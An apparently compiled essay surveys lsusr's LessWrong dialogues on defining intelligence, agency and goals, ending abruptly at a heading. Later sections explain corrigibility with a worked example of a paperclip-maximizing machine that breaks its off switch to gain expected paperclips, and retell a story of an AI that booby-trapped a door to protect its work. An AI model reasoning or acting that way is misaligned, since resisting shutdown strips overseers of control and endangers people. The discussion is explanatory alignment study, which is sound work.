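# lsusr's dialogues on AI, minds and alignment

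## Who lsusr is and which posts are dialogues

lsusr is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, a community blog and forum where people discuss how to reason well and what advanced artificial intelligence might do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, founded the site in March 2009, according to the EA Forum, and seeded it with essays from an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. lsusr has posted there since at least 2019, in a manner distinctive enough that lsusr could run a competition, with a $500 prize, for imitating it.

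lsusr's profile groups the posts into "sequences", LessWrong's word for a set of posts in a reading order. Their subjects run from Daoism and military strategy to how to write. Two of the sequences matter here: "Dialogues on Rationality", and "Bayeswatch", a run of fiction about AI in which much of the thinking happens in talk between colleagues. The profile also invites readers to ask lsusr for a dialogue of their own. About half of the conversations that lsusr has published have nothing to do with AI. The rest take up what intelligence is, whether a capable machine must have goals, and what to make of a simulated person who talks back.

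### Optimizers, value functions and alignment

The arguments about AI rely on three terms. An optimizer is a system that pushes the world toward some states and away from others. A value function is a rule that scores states of the world by how much a system favours them. Alignment is the work of making an AI's behaviour and goals fit what people intend.

A chess program whose value function gives 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss is choosing between two moves. It estimates that the first gives a 60% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a draw, for an expected value of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70. It estimates that the second gives a 50% chance of a win and a 45% chance of a draw, for an expected value of 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, so it plays the second. But if its owner is in the last round of a tournament where only a win is of any use, the owner would score a draw at 0, which makes the first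 move better, 0.60 against 0.50. The program plays the wrong move even though its forecasts are good, because its value function differs from its owner's. More skill at chess would not fix this small failure of alignment.

This case is easy because somebody wrote down the program's value function. For most things, an observer has to guess the value function from behaviour, and it is not obvious where the guessing should stop. One reader of lsusr's *The Teacup Test* (2022) defined an optimizer as any system that shifts probability from some states of the world to others, and accepted that this makes anything that affects reality an optimizer, including a teacup.

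### Socratic questioning and aporia

Most of lsusr's dialogues use some version of Socratic questioning, in which one speaker asks another for a definition, then draws from it a consequence that the other rejects. The method is modeled on that of Socrates in Plato's early dialogues. Some scholars consider this character a reasonable approximation of the historical Socrates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*.

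Plato's *Laches* has a good short example. Socrates asks Laches, a general, what courage is. Laches answers that a courageous man stays at his post and does not run from the enemy. Socrates points out that the Scythian cavalry fight while they retreat, and Laches will not call them cowards. Laches then says that courage is endurance of the soul. Socrates asks whether foolish endurance is courage too, and Laches doesn't want to say so. Laches and his fellow general Nicias make more attempts, but at the end Socrates concludes that they have not found out what courage is. The Greek word for this kind of ending is aporia, which means the speakers admit they are puzzled and have no definition left. Laches can still recognise a brave man, but he no longer believes he can say what makes the man brave.

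lsusr has talked about the technique at some length with Yoav Ravid, another LessWrong writer, in a two-part conversation. In the second part Ravid and lsusr start from Ravid's view that the questioner's job is to sow doubt. lsusr calls that half the job: someone with too little confidence needs the opposite treatment. Nor does a Socratic question need a question mark. A joke or a parable may do the work, or a plain statement of fact.

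lsusr's reason for not simply telling people where they go wrong comes from tutoring physics. Students would say that they had been to class, had done the reading and could do the problem. When lsusr told them to do it, they picked up a pencil and froze. Physics has homework problems that expose this kind of false confidence, but general reasoning mostly lacks them. lsusr instead asks leading questions designed to make a particular flaw in someone's reasoning produce nonsense, and keeps asking until the person notices the nonsense and fixes the flaw without being told.

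The procedure is slightly alarming because whoever chooses the questions also chooses where they lead. Ravid shows how a real partner can resist. lsusr suggests that people overestimate how often they consider the opposite of a piece of advice, since they can't notice the times they fail to. Ravid replies that the comparison still works, because if he gets about as much advice as other people and reverses more of it in total, he also reverses a larger share. That is a fair point if he can observe other people's totals better than his own failures, but neither of them examines whether he can. lsusr asks another question instead of answering.

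*Book Review: Open Socrates*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection. The reviewer holds that the paradoxes supposed to make Socratic inquiry necessary pose no problem for ordinary reasoning from evidence, and that Plato's speakers constantly draw on experience and observation. If that is right, questioning can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but someone still has to find out which of them is false.

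lsusr doesn't seem to regard puzzlement as a defect in a conversation, though. lsusr, in *Non-Confusion*, talks with a user called SilverFlame, who had left Christianity and rebuilt an ethical system on whichever moral convictions would not budge under deliberate attempts to shift them. lsusr finds nothing there to untangle, and treats that as the difficulty. A confused person has a contradiction to trace back to its root; a person who is not confused has nothing to trace, and may still be wrong. SilverFlame proposes running checks, as one would on software, and otherwise trusting the world to supply surprises. lsusr wants something more active, a way to make oneself produce an obviously wrong answer, and the two of them do not find one.

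lsusr's method also involves a good deal of teasing. lsusr and Ravid (2023) discuss "trolling" in the first part of their conversation, and lsusr calls it indispensable to a teacher of rationality. A teacher is an authority who has to train students to doubt authorities, so the students need practice at catching the teacher out. lsusr then demonstrates by announcing that Ravid has made a convincing case against trolling and that teachers should give it up. Ravid, who has made no such case, sees the joke at once. Even a line under lsusr's own name may therefore be trolling, and a line that lsusr gives to Socrates is even weaker evidence of lsusr's opinions.

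### The posts

The conversations that bear on AI, minds or values, with a few neighbours that readers might mistake for them, fall into four kinds. Two of the posts are inventions with ancient Greeks in them:

- *Zeno walks into a bar* (August 2019). Zeno asks a German called Max how an arrow can get past an endless series of halfway points. It is about physics, not AI.
- *The Teacup Test* (October 2022). Xenophon wants to work on alignment, and Socrates asks him what an intelligence is.

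In two more, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, supplies the other speaker's lines:

- *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy so I simulated him instead* (2021). lsusr interviews an imitation Yudkowsky, having first told it that it is one.
- A conversation with a simulated Elon Musk (2021), in which lsusr tries out how the imitation reacts to being simulated. The podcast Clearer Thinking played it in *An interview with an A.I. (with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon)*, its episode of 30 September 2021.

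lsusr has also published exchanges with real people, none of them about AI:

- *A Socratic dialogue with my student* (December 2023). lsusr and a teenage debater, Noam, discuss student loans, charity and the moral weight of animals.
- *What is the next level of rationality?* (December 2023), with its sequel. lsusr and Ravid ask what should come after Yudkowsky's essays, and how Socratic dialogue works.
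- *Non-Confusion*. lsusr and SilverFlame ask what to do when one's beliefs seem to be in order.

The last kind is fiction that moves by conversation:

- *Bayeswatch* (from 2021). Colleagues discuss, among other things, a machine that can design hardware and has no concept of an outside world. Lsusr later quoted that passage in a comment on whether an AI needs goals, so here at least the story and the author's stated view are close.

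*Zeno walks into a bar* is the earliest of the dated posts and, though it isn't about machines, it gives a fair idea of how lsusr builds a dialogue. Zeno shoots an arrow at a target ten metres away. Before it arrives it must reach the halfway point, and before that the point halfway to the halfway point, and so on without end, so it seems never to get started. Max asks how far apart the points are and how long the arrow is, rather than giving the mathematician's usual reply that infinitely many shrinking distances can add up to a finite one. After four halvings the gap is five eighths of a metre, and the arrow is a metre long, so it can be at both points at once. Zeno then applies his argument to just the tip of the arrow and, deep into the night, to a high-energy particle. Max replies that the distance is now smaller than the minimum uncertainty in a particle's position.

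Max then asks what prompted all this. Zeno replies that he wanted to know how to define a particle's momentum at a single instant. Max says Zeno could have just asked, and answers the question in one sentence.

The physics here is a joke with some real parts. Textbook quantum mechanics has a tradeoff between uncertainty about position and uncertainty about momentum, but it sets no fixed minimum for either. A smallest meaningful length is a conjecture from attempts to combine quantum theory with gravity. One reader didn't see the point of the dialogue. Another guessed it was "humor, of the slightly mind-sharpening sort", and lsusr confirmed this. The dialogue is still instructive, because an argument that looks airtight in the abstract fails when someone asks for the numbers, and the question the questioner cared about turns out to be a different and easier one. Max can give an answer at the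 end, unlike Socrates in *The Teacup Test*.

In the conversations with real people, lsusr controls only one side. Lsusr says a related series of video dialogues grew out of private talks with a friend and about a year of trial and error. Exactly two people may speak, and both must be curious about the subject and sincere about seeking the truth. The form also suits lsusr, who admits to Ravid to being "awful at guessing what readers will and won't understand" but can ask a partner. This may not help third parties. Ravid enjoyed the conversation enormously but commented below it that he had yet to find a dialogue of this sort great to read. Another commenter agreed, and thought that a distilled version would give readers most of the value but take nearly as much work as an ordinary post.

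An invented dialogue, by contrast, reads well because its author has cut the wandering, but the author also decides how good the losing side's answers are. If Xenophon gives up a definition too early, nobody in the dialogue can object, though LessWrong readers tend to do so in the comments.

### Dialogue as a LessWrong form

lsusr did not bring this way of arguing to the site. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)*, a tag that collects such posts, carries a description that Ravid last edited in 2021: the conversation is fictional and "the subject matter is not". In practice the tag is looser than that, and lsusr's exchange with the student appears under it. Since then LessWrong has also built a tool for real exchanges, which *Announcing Dialogues* describes as a space for a few invited people to speak with each other. Ravid and lsusr used it for their conversation.

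Yudkowsky has written more fictional dialogues than anyone else on the tag's list, from short pieces on identity and morality in 2008 to very long ones on AI in 2025. Others have used the form for narrower technical disputes. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote a 46-minute read in which he argues with himself about whether a certain kind of reward would produce scheming machines. Some stories also argue through dialogue, including *Bayeswatch* and *Moral Reality Check*. In the latter, two colleagues at an AI company quarrel over whether an intelligent system's goals could be anything at all or tend toward a universal morality, and one of them turns out to have got some of the arguments from the company's own model.

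Two of Yudkowsky's pieces make useful comparisons. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (October 2018), about a fifteen-minute read, is set in a world that has aircraft but lacks Newton's mechanics. A researcher named Beth explains to a doubter, Alfonso, why nobody yet knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, and why they must first study some odd-looking mathematics. The rocket stands for AI. "On Fleshling Safety" (October 2025), a 79-minute read, reverses the usual debate by having two machine beings, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether creatures made of flesh could ever become a danger.

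*The Teacup Test* takes two minutes to read, and the rocket dialogue is more than seven times as long. In the rocket dialogue, Beth knows something that Alfonso doesn't and explains it in response to his objections. A reader who finishes it gets a position and an analogy that may or may not fit AI. In *The Teacup Test*, lsusr's Socrates asks Xenophon to define intelligence, refutes each definition he offers, and leaves without explaining anything. The post drew 32 comments, compared with 44 for the rocket dialogue, and several of the 32 try to supply the definition that Xenophon could not.

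## What counts as intelligence: "The Teacup Test"

Xenophon tells Socrates that he wants to get into alignment because an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will destroy humanity if nobody stops it. Socrates says he understands "artificial" and "general", and asks what an intelligence is. Every definition Xenophon then gives has to exclude teacups, a requirement Socrates comes to call the teacup test.

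Xenophon weakens his position considerably by letting the word "general" pass without discussion. LessWrong's page *General intelligence* explains the idea with animals. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver able to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky's working definition of intelligence in 2008 was similar. It required efficient optimization across many domains, which a teacup would be unlikely to achieve.

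Xenophon first answers that an intelligence is a kind of optimizer. Socrates replies that his teacup is an optimizer too, because it keeps his iced tea cold, as he wishes. This doesn't refute Xenophon's definition, just as the existence of dogs doesn't refute the claim that a horse is a kind of animal. If the cup is an optimizer but isn't intelligent, the definition is incomplete, and Xenophon still has to say which kind of optimizer he means.

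Xenophon says that an optimizer can't do just one thing; it must take different actions under different circumstances. Socrates answers that his cup keeps tea cold in summer and hot in winter: "Somehow it knows to keep hot things hot and cold things cold." One commenter recognised an old joke in which an AI researcher names the thermos bottle as the greatest invention of all time, for the same reason. The counterexample is weak because the cup slows the flow of heat through its wall all year, and the different results come from the weather. Xenophon starts to reply, "But—", and doesn't finish. To go on, he would have needed a rule for when two actions count as the same, and the lack of one causes trouble again later.

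Next he says that an intelligence must act on its environment. Socrates replies that there are yogis in the Levant who sit on lotus thrones and do nothing. This counterexample mostly works, since a person can sit still without losing their intelligence. It works less well over a whole life because, as a commenter pointed out, even a yogi must sometimes feed himself and deal with other people.

Xenophon retreats again, saying that an intelligence needn't act as long as it has the choice. Socrates picks up a rock and says that it chooses never to do anything. Xenophon calls this ridiculous and Socrates agrees, but neither says what is wrong with the rock. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a similar case, a "cheese-craving stone" that sits in a maze. A common measure of goal-directedness is how well one can predict a thing's behaviour by assuming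 that it pursues some goal. The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour and its random behaviour are identical. The usual fix is a rule that nothing can have a goal it is unable to affect, which excludes both the stone and Socrates' rock. One of lsusr's readers suggested a rougher test, in which a human and the teacup are each told to win a chess match or die. The human can at least take up chess, while the teacup "will die". Another reader thought the teacup did better because it is indifferent to blackmail.

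### The belief-value uncertainty principle

Xenophon tries once more to infer intelligence from behaviour, saying that any intelligent being in a box would try to escape. Socrates answers that yogis willingly box themselves up in monasteries. Xenophon now sees a general difficulty, which he calls the belief-value uncertainty principle. An observer can't tell whether a motionless yogi wants stillness and is very good at it, wants to act and is hopeless at it, or wants to act but wrongly believes that sitting still is the way to do it.

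Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version. They split a person into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the scores into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows π and wants to recover p and R from the equation p(R) = π. Suppose that the yogi can sit or get up, and that he always sits:

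- R gives 1 for sitting and 0 for getting up, and the planner picks the action with the highest score. He sits.
- R gives −1 for sitting and 0 for getting up, and the planner picks the action with the lowest score. He sits.
- R gives 0 for everything, and the planner sits whatever the scores are. He sits.

Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Surprisingly, a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Flipping the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the yogi who loves stillness and the perverse yogi who hates it come out about equally simple. The silly explanations are also among the shortest, while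 a realistic account of a human being, biases included, is probably much longer, though they argue for this last claim and do not prove it. More observation can't help either, because the observer in their setup already knows what the person would do in every situation.

They say that this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. We consider the yogi successful at sitting because we assume that a person with working legs who wanted to get up would do so.

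Xenophon instead reasons that if behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent, intelligence must be an internal characteristic. That is too quick, because sitting still is an unusually uninformative kind of behaviour. If the yogi got up and beat ten grandmasters in a row, he would have shown that he can produce very good chess moves, even if he had been trying to lose. Failure is weaker evidence than success. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that the best player at a poker table may still lose through bad luck. Looking inside also still requires a definition of intelligence. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* calls it a natural move, but one that achieves nothing without a clear concept of what to look for.

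### What a teacup optimizes

Xenophon now says that an intelligence optimizes its external environment according to an internal model of the world. Socrates replies that the cup's model is its own temperature and its value function is "Absolute distance from room temperature".

The model is the easier half to deal with. A cup's temperature does carry information about the tea and the air, as a thermometer's does. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires more of a goal-based agent, which must use a model to evaluate possible actions, as a robot taxi does when it compares routes until it finds one that arrives in time. A thermostat only reacts, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) places any model a thermostat has in its design. The cup doesn't compare actions, so Xenophon needed to say what the model is for.

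The value function deserves a calculation, which neither the dialogue nor its comments attempt. By Newton's law of cooling, the gap between the tea and the room shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. A gap that starts at d₀ is therefore d₀ × e^(−kt) after t minutes, where k is larger for a cup that lets heat through more easily. Take k = 0.02 for an ordinary cup and k = 0.002 for a good flask, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, and wait half an hour:

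| | Room | Tea at start | Ordinary cup after 30 min | Flask after 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 25°C | 5°C | 14.0°C (gap 11.0) | 6.2°C (gap 18.8) |
| Winter | 15°C | 85°C | 53.4°C (gap 38.4) | 80.9°C (gap 65.9) |

Socrates doesn't say whether the cup's goal is a large or a small temperature gap. He began by praising it for keeping cold tea cold, which implies a large gap. But the gap never grows, so the cup always fails at that goal. If the goal is a small gap, the cup succeeds, but then the flask does worse than the cup, and a puddle of tea on the floor would probably do better than either. The temperature readings fit equally well with a cup that is bad at keeping the gap large and one that is good at making it small. This is an example of the belief-value uncertainty principle, which Xenophon has just stated and could have used here.

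Another test is to obstruct the cup's cooling. If the ordinary cup is wrapped in a cloth that halves k to 0.01, the gap after half an hour in summer is 14.8 degrees instead of 11.0. A thermostat in a draughty room compensates by running the heater for longer, but the cup does nothing to make up for the cloth. So "distance from room temperature" correctly names a quantity that falls, but the cup doesn't regulate it. Xenophon instead replies that the cup is too passive, and Socrates fairly points out that passivity was not part of the definition.

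### Hard-coding and Bayesian agents

Socrates then proposes a machine with artificial skin that feels the cup's temperature, adds ice to cold cups and lights a fire under hot ones. (A commenter wondered whether the ice and the fire were the wrong way round, but as written, the machine makes cold tea colder and hot tea hotter, which is what Socrates wanted from his cup.) This is a much better counterexample than the cup because the machine senses, acts and can widen the gap. Xenophon objects that it's all hard-coded. Socrates replies that intelligence would then depend on whether somebody designed the thing, and that if the gods had carefully designed humans to do their bidding, humans would not be intelligent.

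Socrates conflates being hard-coded with being designed. A hard-coded machine has a fixed response to each situation, but a machine's designer may have built it to learn. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat isn't an agent because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint, without weighing what the situation means. This argument doesn't depend on where the thermostat came from.

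A commenter recommended François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* as another solution, because it accounts for what a system's creator has built in. Chollet, an AI researcher, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a library of openings and ten million practice games while the other needed only the rules and a hundred games, the second is more intelligent. Socrates' machine never learns a skill, so it would score zero. Humans made by the gods would still learn languages, so they would score as well as any other humans.

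Xenophon takes neither option and starts again by "tabooing" the words "intelligent" and "optimizer". Tabooing is a LessWrong habit of banning a word so that people have to say what they mean by it. He says a Bayesian agent uses what it senses to form a probability distribution over models of the world, then acts according to a value function. Socrates says that his teacup fits this description, and Xenophon concedes that it does.

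A teacup does not meet Xenophon's definition of intelligence, which requires holding a probability distribution over models of the world. This means giving some weight to each of several accounts of the world and shifting the weights as evidence comes in. An agent that touches a warm cup might put 80% on fresh tea and 20% on a cup left in the sun, then change those numbers on seeing a window. The teacup itself has a single temperature and no competing hypotheses. The definition's weakness is that it may be too narrow. Nobody holds a full distribution over models of the world, so the definition, read strictly, may exclude people too.

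### A system that would adapt

Xenophon's last definition is the best one: intelligent systems are those that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Socrates rejects it with the reply "Teacup test."

The definition is almost word for word the one Kenton, Kumar and colleagues gave in *Discovering Agents* (2022), which appeared two months before the dialogue. They wanted to distinguish agents from things that are useful by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would adjust them once it learned that its customers had changed.

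Their example is a mouse on three squares of icy floor. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this. The two probabilities swap and the mouse goes left, which passes the first check. The second check is whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice does. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should not change its choice. Something that passes both checks is making a decision, in their sense.

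One commenter applied this test to the teacup. Heat flows from the air to the cup and then to the tea. The cup would conduct heat the same way if it held another person's tea, or a frog that will jump out, so the system contains no agent. Another commenter applied the test to the machine with the artificial skin, which would keep adding ice to cold cups in a world where ice made tea hotter.

Somebody answered that this depends completely on how you describe the policy. If the cup's policy is to transmit heat according to physics, the policy never changes, but if it is "get hotter", it changes to "get colder" in cold air.

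This reply is weaker than it sounds, because swapping hot air for cold changes the cup's input, whereas the definition concerns a change in how the cup's action affects the world. An objector could instead call the cup's action "warming the tea". In a world where heat made tea colder, that action would become "cooling the tea", and the cup would seem to have adapted. But this description includes the effect in the action, so the same action could never have a different effect. The cup fails the test once action and effect are treated as separate variables, as the test requires.

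Still, somebody has to choose the variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kenton and colleagues as conceding this and builds a general argument on it. The paper argues that to decide whether a thing is an agent, one must first settle where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. It regards each choice as arbitrary. A rock can have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C can have the goal of 20°C. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is hard to say whether the goal is, for example, this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

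Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument supports the commenter who said that description matters, but it doesn't support Socrates, because a result that depends on a frame can be definite once the frame is fixed. For example, a car has a definite speed once a frame of reference is chosen.

Xenophon should be more bothered by what the definition leaves out. A thermostat fails because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because nothing in the policy changes after training. The definition can therefore exclude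 a program that beats every human at chess. Today's language models are a harder case. Their weights are frozen too, but a model can change what it does when told that a command now deletes files instead of saving them. Xenophon was looking for a definition of intelligence, but Kenton and colleagues offered theirs only as a definition of agents.

### Degrees, and danger without a definition

Several readers thought Socrates was asking the wrong kind of question. One saw intelligence as mostly a matter of degree, so a teacup might have slightly more of it than a rock, and GPT-3 far more than either. Researchers build scales of this sort. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one for purpose that runs from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for a system that maintains self-directed agency across contexts. A blog post from Poggio Lab uses no numbers and ranks A at least as high as B if A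 can imitate B so well that B can't tell the difference. A teacup would presumably rank lowest by this test, because it can't tell any two things apart.

A scale of intelligence answers the complaint that every definition must either include or exclude the teacup. But Socrates could still ask what the scale measures, and the scale alone doesn't show at what point the danger begins.

The same reader made a better point, that the danger doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. If the worry is that badly made chairs will collapse, arguing about whether a stool or a rock you can sit on is a chair is mostly a distraction. Similarly, someone may build a machine that kills everyone, whether or not it counts as intelligent. That seems right, but a chair inspector knows to check the legs, and it's less clear what to check in an AI. Another commenter wanted people who worry about AGI to say which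 qualities of intelligent agents worry them, and doubted that the language models of the day had those qualities. Citing the critic Gary Marcus, this commenter said that scaling the models up had failed to fix some extremely simple logical mistakes.

That was reasonable to say in 2022. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers made this progress without first settling what intelligence is. The commenter also guessed that the fix might need some innovation besides scale, which was partly right, since new training methods produced much of the improvement.

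### Is alignment bunk?

As Xenophon's definitions get better, Socrates' refutations get shorter. He gives reasons for rejecting the early ones, only a verdict on the Bayesian agent, and two words on the last definition. A real conversation partner would have asked which part of the cup holds the probability distribution. Xenophon doesn't ask, and a reader moving quickly from joke to joke may conclude that all the definitions failed equally badly. lsusr may have left these gaps on purpose, given the view that students need practice at catching their teacher's mistakes. If so, the commenters who applied *Discovering Agents* to the cup got that practice.

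The dialogue also ends quickly. Xenophon asks whether the whole field of AI alignment is bunk because intelligence isn't a meaningful concept. Socrates says, "Maybe. Bye!", and Xenophon calls after him that it was a joke. Xenophon's question is the one sentence in the dialogue that a sceptic might want to quote, but he takes it back.

Even if nobody can define intelligence well, it doesn't follow that the field is bunk. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, but vaccines work regardless. Alignment doesn't depend on the word "intelligence" either. A chess program that settles for a draw when its owner needs a win is misaligned, and we can say so without deciding whether it is intelligent. One commenter admitted to being very confused and having no definition that beats the teacup test, but still wouldn't call the field bunk. The commenter suggested that "intelligence" might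 only measure how hard something is for one's own mind to predict. Even then, some things would be too complicated to predict, and we would have good reason to want some idea of what they will do.

The dialogue is a stronger objection to arguments that treat intelligent systems as dangerous by definition. lsusr makes this objection directly in a comment elsewhere, criticizing people who treat "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" and "world optimizer" as synonyms.

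## Whether a powerful AI must have goals

Vi and Miriam, the main characters of lsusr's *Bayeswatch* stories, work for an agency that hunts down dangerous AIs. Between missions they discuss which machines are dangerous and why.

The first episode describes a machine that is good at its job but has no goals. People give it the prices of components and it returns a design. In the lines Lsusr quoted, it can work out how the solar system behaves without knowing what the solar system is. If the price of mirrors doubled, it would presumably return a design with fewer mirrors. A machine that tried to lower the price by buying a mirror factory would be very different, even if it were no better at engineering.

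In the fourth episode, Miriam describes a machine that did act on its surroundings. An engineer built it before the industry had standard designs, and Miriam never learned what it was for. It finished its task, turned the courtyard outside into a garden of printed crystal, and switched itself off. Vi looks at a photograph of the garden, calls it the most beautiful thing she has ever seen, and asks why they can't program a machine to make another.

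Miriam answers that the machine erased its own source code, and that the garden came from an unusual combination of scarce resources and good priors. A prior is what a system takes to be likely before it sees any evidence, so a system with good priors can learn a lot from very little evidence. She says that good priors are dangerous, and that it was lucky the machine didn't turn the universe into paperclips. (Making paperclips is LessWrong's stock example of a trivial goal that a machine pursues until nothing is left for anyone else.) Vi adds that a simulation can't supply real scarcity, so they couldn't safely make the garden in one either.

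Vi's point is doubtful, since programmers can limit a simulated machine's materials and computing time. Miriam's is more interesting, but she moves too quickly from "learns well" to "might consume the universe". The machine in the first episode could have excellent priors about engineering and still do nothing except return designs. The other machine was dangerous because it wanted something in the courtyard. It had mined the front door to protect the garden while it worked and never disarmed the mine, which went off as Miriam and her mentor were leaving. When Vi asks why the AI wanted to kill them, Miriam says it didn't care about them at all.

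### The four-step argument

lsusr has also complained about the move from capability to catastrophe without using any characters. In *Book Review: The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*, lsusr admits to having read Christian's book with an axe to grind, and to having found it fantastic anyway. A commenter asked where the axe had come from. Lsusr replied that people kept making the same "shaky argument" in private conversations:

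1. Machine learning is growing more powerful and will soon overtake people.
2. Machine learning is the same thing as AI, which is the same thing as a world optimizer, a system that chooses actions for their effect on the future state of the whole world.
3. World optimizers can easily turn the universe into paperclips by accident.
4. Machine learning must therefore halt until somebody solves alignment.

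lsusr doesn't attribute this argument to AI researchers, or even say that its conclusion is wrong. It annoys lsusr in the way that an incoherent but popular political platform does. lsusr accepts that machine learning is growing more powerful, with some quibbles about how it will get to superintelligence. lsusr also accepts the danger of world optimizers in theory, while remarking that theory is often very different from practice. The trouble is the claim that machine learning, AI and world optimizers are all one thing, which settles by definition a question about what people will actually build. lsusr can imagine a superintelligent machine that isn't a world optimizer, and without that step the argument falls apart.

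This objection is right about the argument as stated, but a defender can repair the argument by claiming only that somebody will eventually build a world optimizer, not that every machine-learning system must be one. lsusr replies that superintelligence may be easier to build than a world optimizer. If so, people could have very capable and fairly harmless machines for years before they had the dangerous kind, and could use them to prepare. lsusr offers this prediction about engineering only as a possibility.

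The comment doesn't discuss whether a halt would be a good idea in itself, but the characters in *Bayeswatch* argue about policing AI. Miriam says that the greatest casualty of regulation is novel machines, and that today the agency would shut down the garden machine before it made the garden. In a later episode she says that Bayeswatch makes a catastrophe more likely, just as putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood pile up. The analogy is shaky because a small AI accident removes nothing comparable to the wood that a small fire burns. The better argument for tolerating a few small accidents is probably that people may learn from them.

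A machine imitation of Sherine, an opponent of the agency, goes further and calls Bayeswatch "a textbook case of regulatory capture", meaning that private interests have taken over the regulator. Vi replies that AI threatens all life, and the two then call each other a fascist thug and a mad supervillain. One reader reasonably wanted to know who funds Bayeswatch and how anybody could have captured it, which neither character discusses.

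### Why goals make a machine hard to switch off

lsusr's most detailed statement on goals is a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). A consequentialist AI, in this discussion, is one that chooses what to do by how the world will end up, usually long afterwards. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Byrnes uses a strict version, in which the AI also repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and doesn't press the switch itself or talk anyone into pressing it.

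Pursuing a goal and accepting shutdown don't fit together well. Suppose a machine cares only about how many paperclips there will eventually be. It expects to make a million if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off now, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 900,000 paperclips on average. If it breaks the switch, and doing so uses up the metal for ten paperclips, it can expect 999,990. So it breaks the switch, even though it has no fear of death or dislike of its owners.

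One proposed remedy, called indifference, adjusts the scores so that the machine does equally well whether or not the switch is used. The machine then has no reason to break the switch, but also no reason to use even one paperclip's worth of metal to repair it. Byrnes therefore considers indifference progress but thinks the problem remains unsolved. A commenter who has written papers on these methods thinks it is largely solved.

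One well-known argument that a powerful AI would be a consequentialist, which Byrnes takes from Yudkowsky, concerns a man in a restaurant who will pay a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for mushroom, and another cent to swap the mushroom for pineapple. After a hundred swaps he has the pizza he started with and is a dollar poorer. An agent that cares about outcomes should avoid this, so its choices should look as though it were maximizing some consistent score. But Byrnes points out that the man may not care about pizza. He may simply enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case he got what he wanted for his dollar. The argument shows how to pursue future outcomes well, but not that a capable agent must care only about future outcomes.

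### Local and stateless systems

Lsusr agrees with Byrnes about this, and adds that humans are a cliché example of caring about the journey. Lsusr then describes two ways for an intelligence to avoid being a consequentialist. It can be local, meaning it deals only with what is very near it in space and time, or stateless, meaning it maps an input to an output and keeps no memory between uses. The design machine is stateless. If its owner runs it a thousand times, the last run is exactly like the first, and no process exists between runs that could resist a shutdown.

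For such machines, lsusr says, "corrigibility is almost the default". A stateless intelligence has no external world to optimize, so this holds even if the machine is neither stupid nor locked in a box. *Book Review: The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian* makes a milder claim, that corrigibility is easy enough for machines with a constrained view of reality but hard for those trying to optimize the real world, because human interference is then an obstacle to get around.

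lsusr also thinks that the safer kinds are easier to build. Stateless systems are the easiest because they are just mathematics. Local systems come next, since physical parts affect only their neighbours, and consequentialist systems are the hardest because they have to produce effects far away out of parts that act nearby. The last step isn't very convincing. Every human being who has planned a holiday consists entirely of parts that act nearby. lsusr grants that the thing can be done and says that it is hard, but physics alone doesn't tell us how hard.

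A bigger problem with the claim that a stateless system has no world to optimize is that the system's surroundings can store the results of its actions. For example, a chess program might take a position and return a good move, but remember nothing. Although a single use only answers a question, using it forty times in a row steers the game toward checkmate, because the board carries the result of each move forward to the next.

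A commenter on Byrnes's post added that consequentialism belongs more to the process that selects a system than to the system itself. If a company kept whichever version of the design machine produced the best-selling devices, it might end up with a machine whose designs manipulate customers, even though the machine contains no representation of customers.

### Byrnes's proposal and his reply

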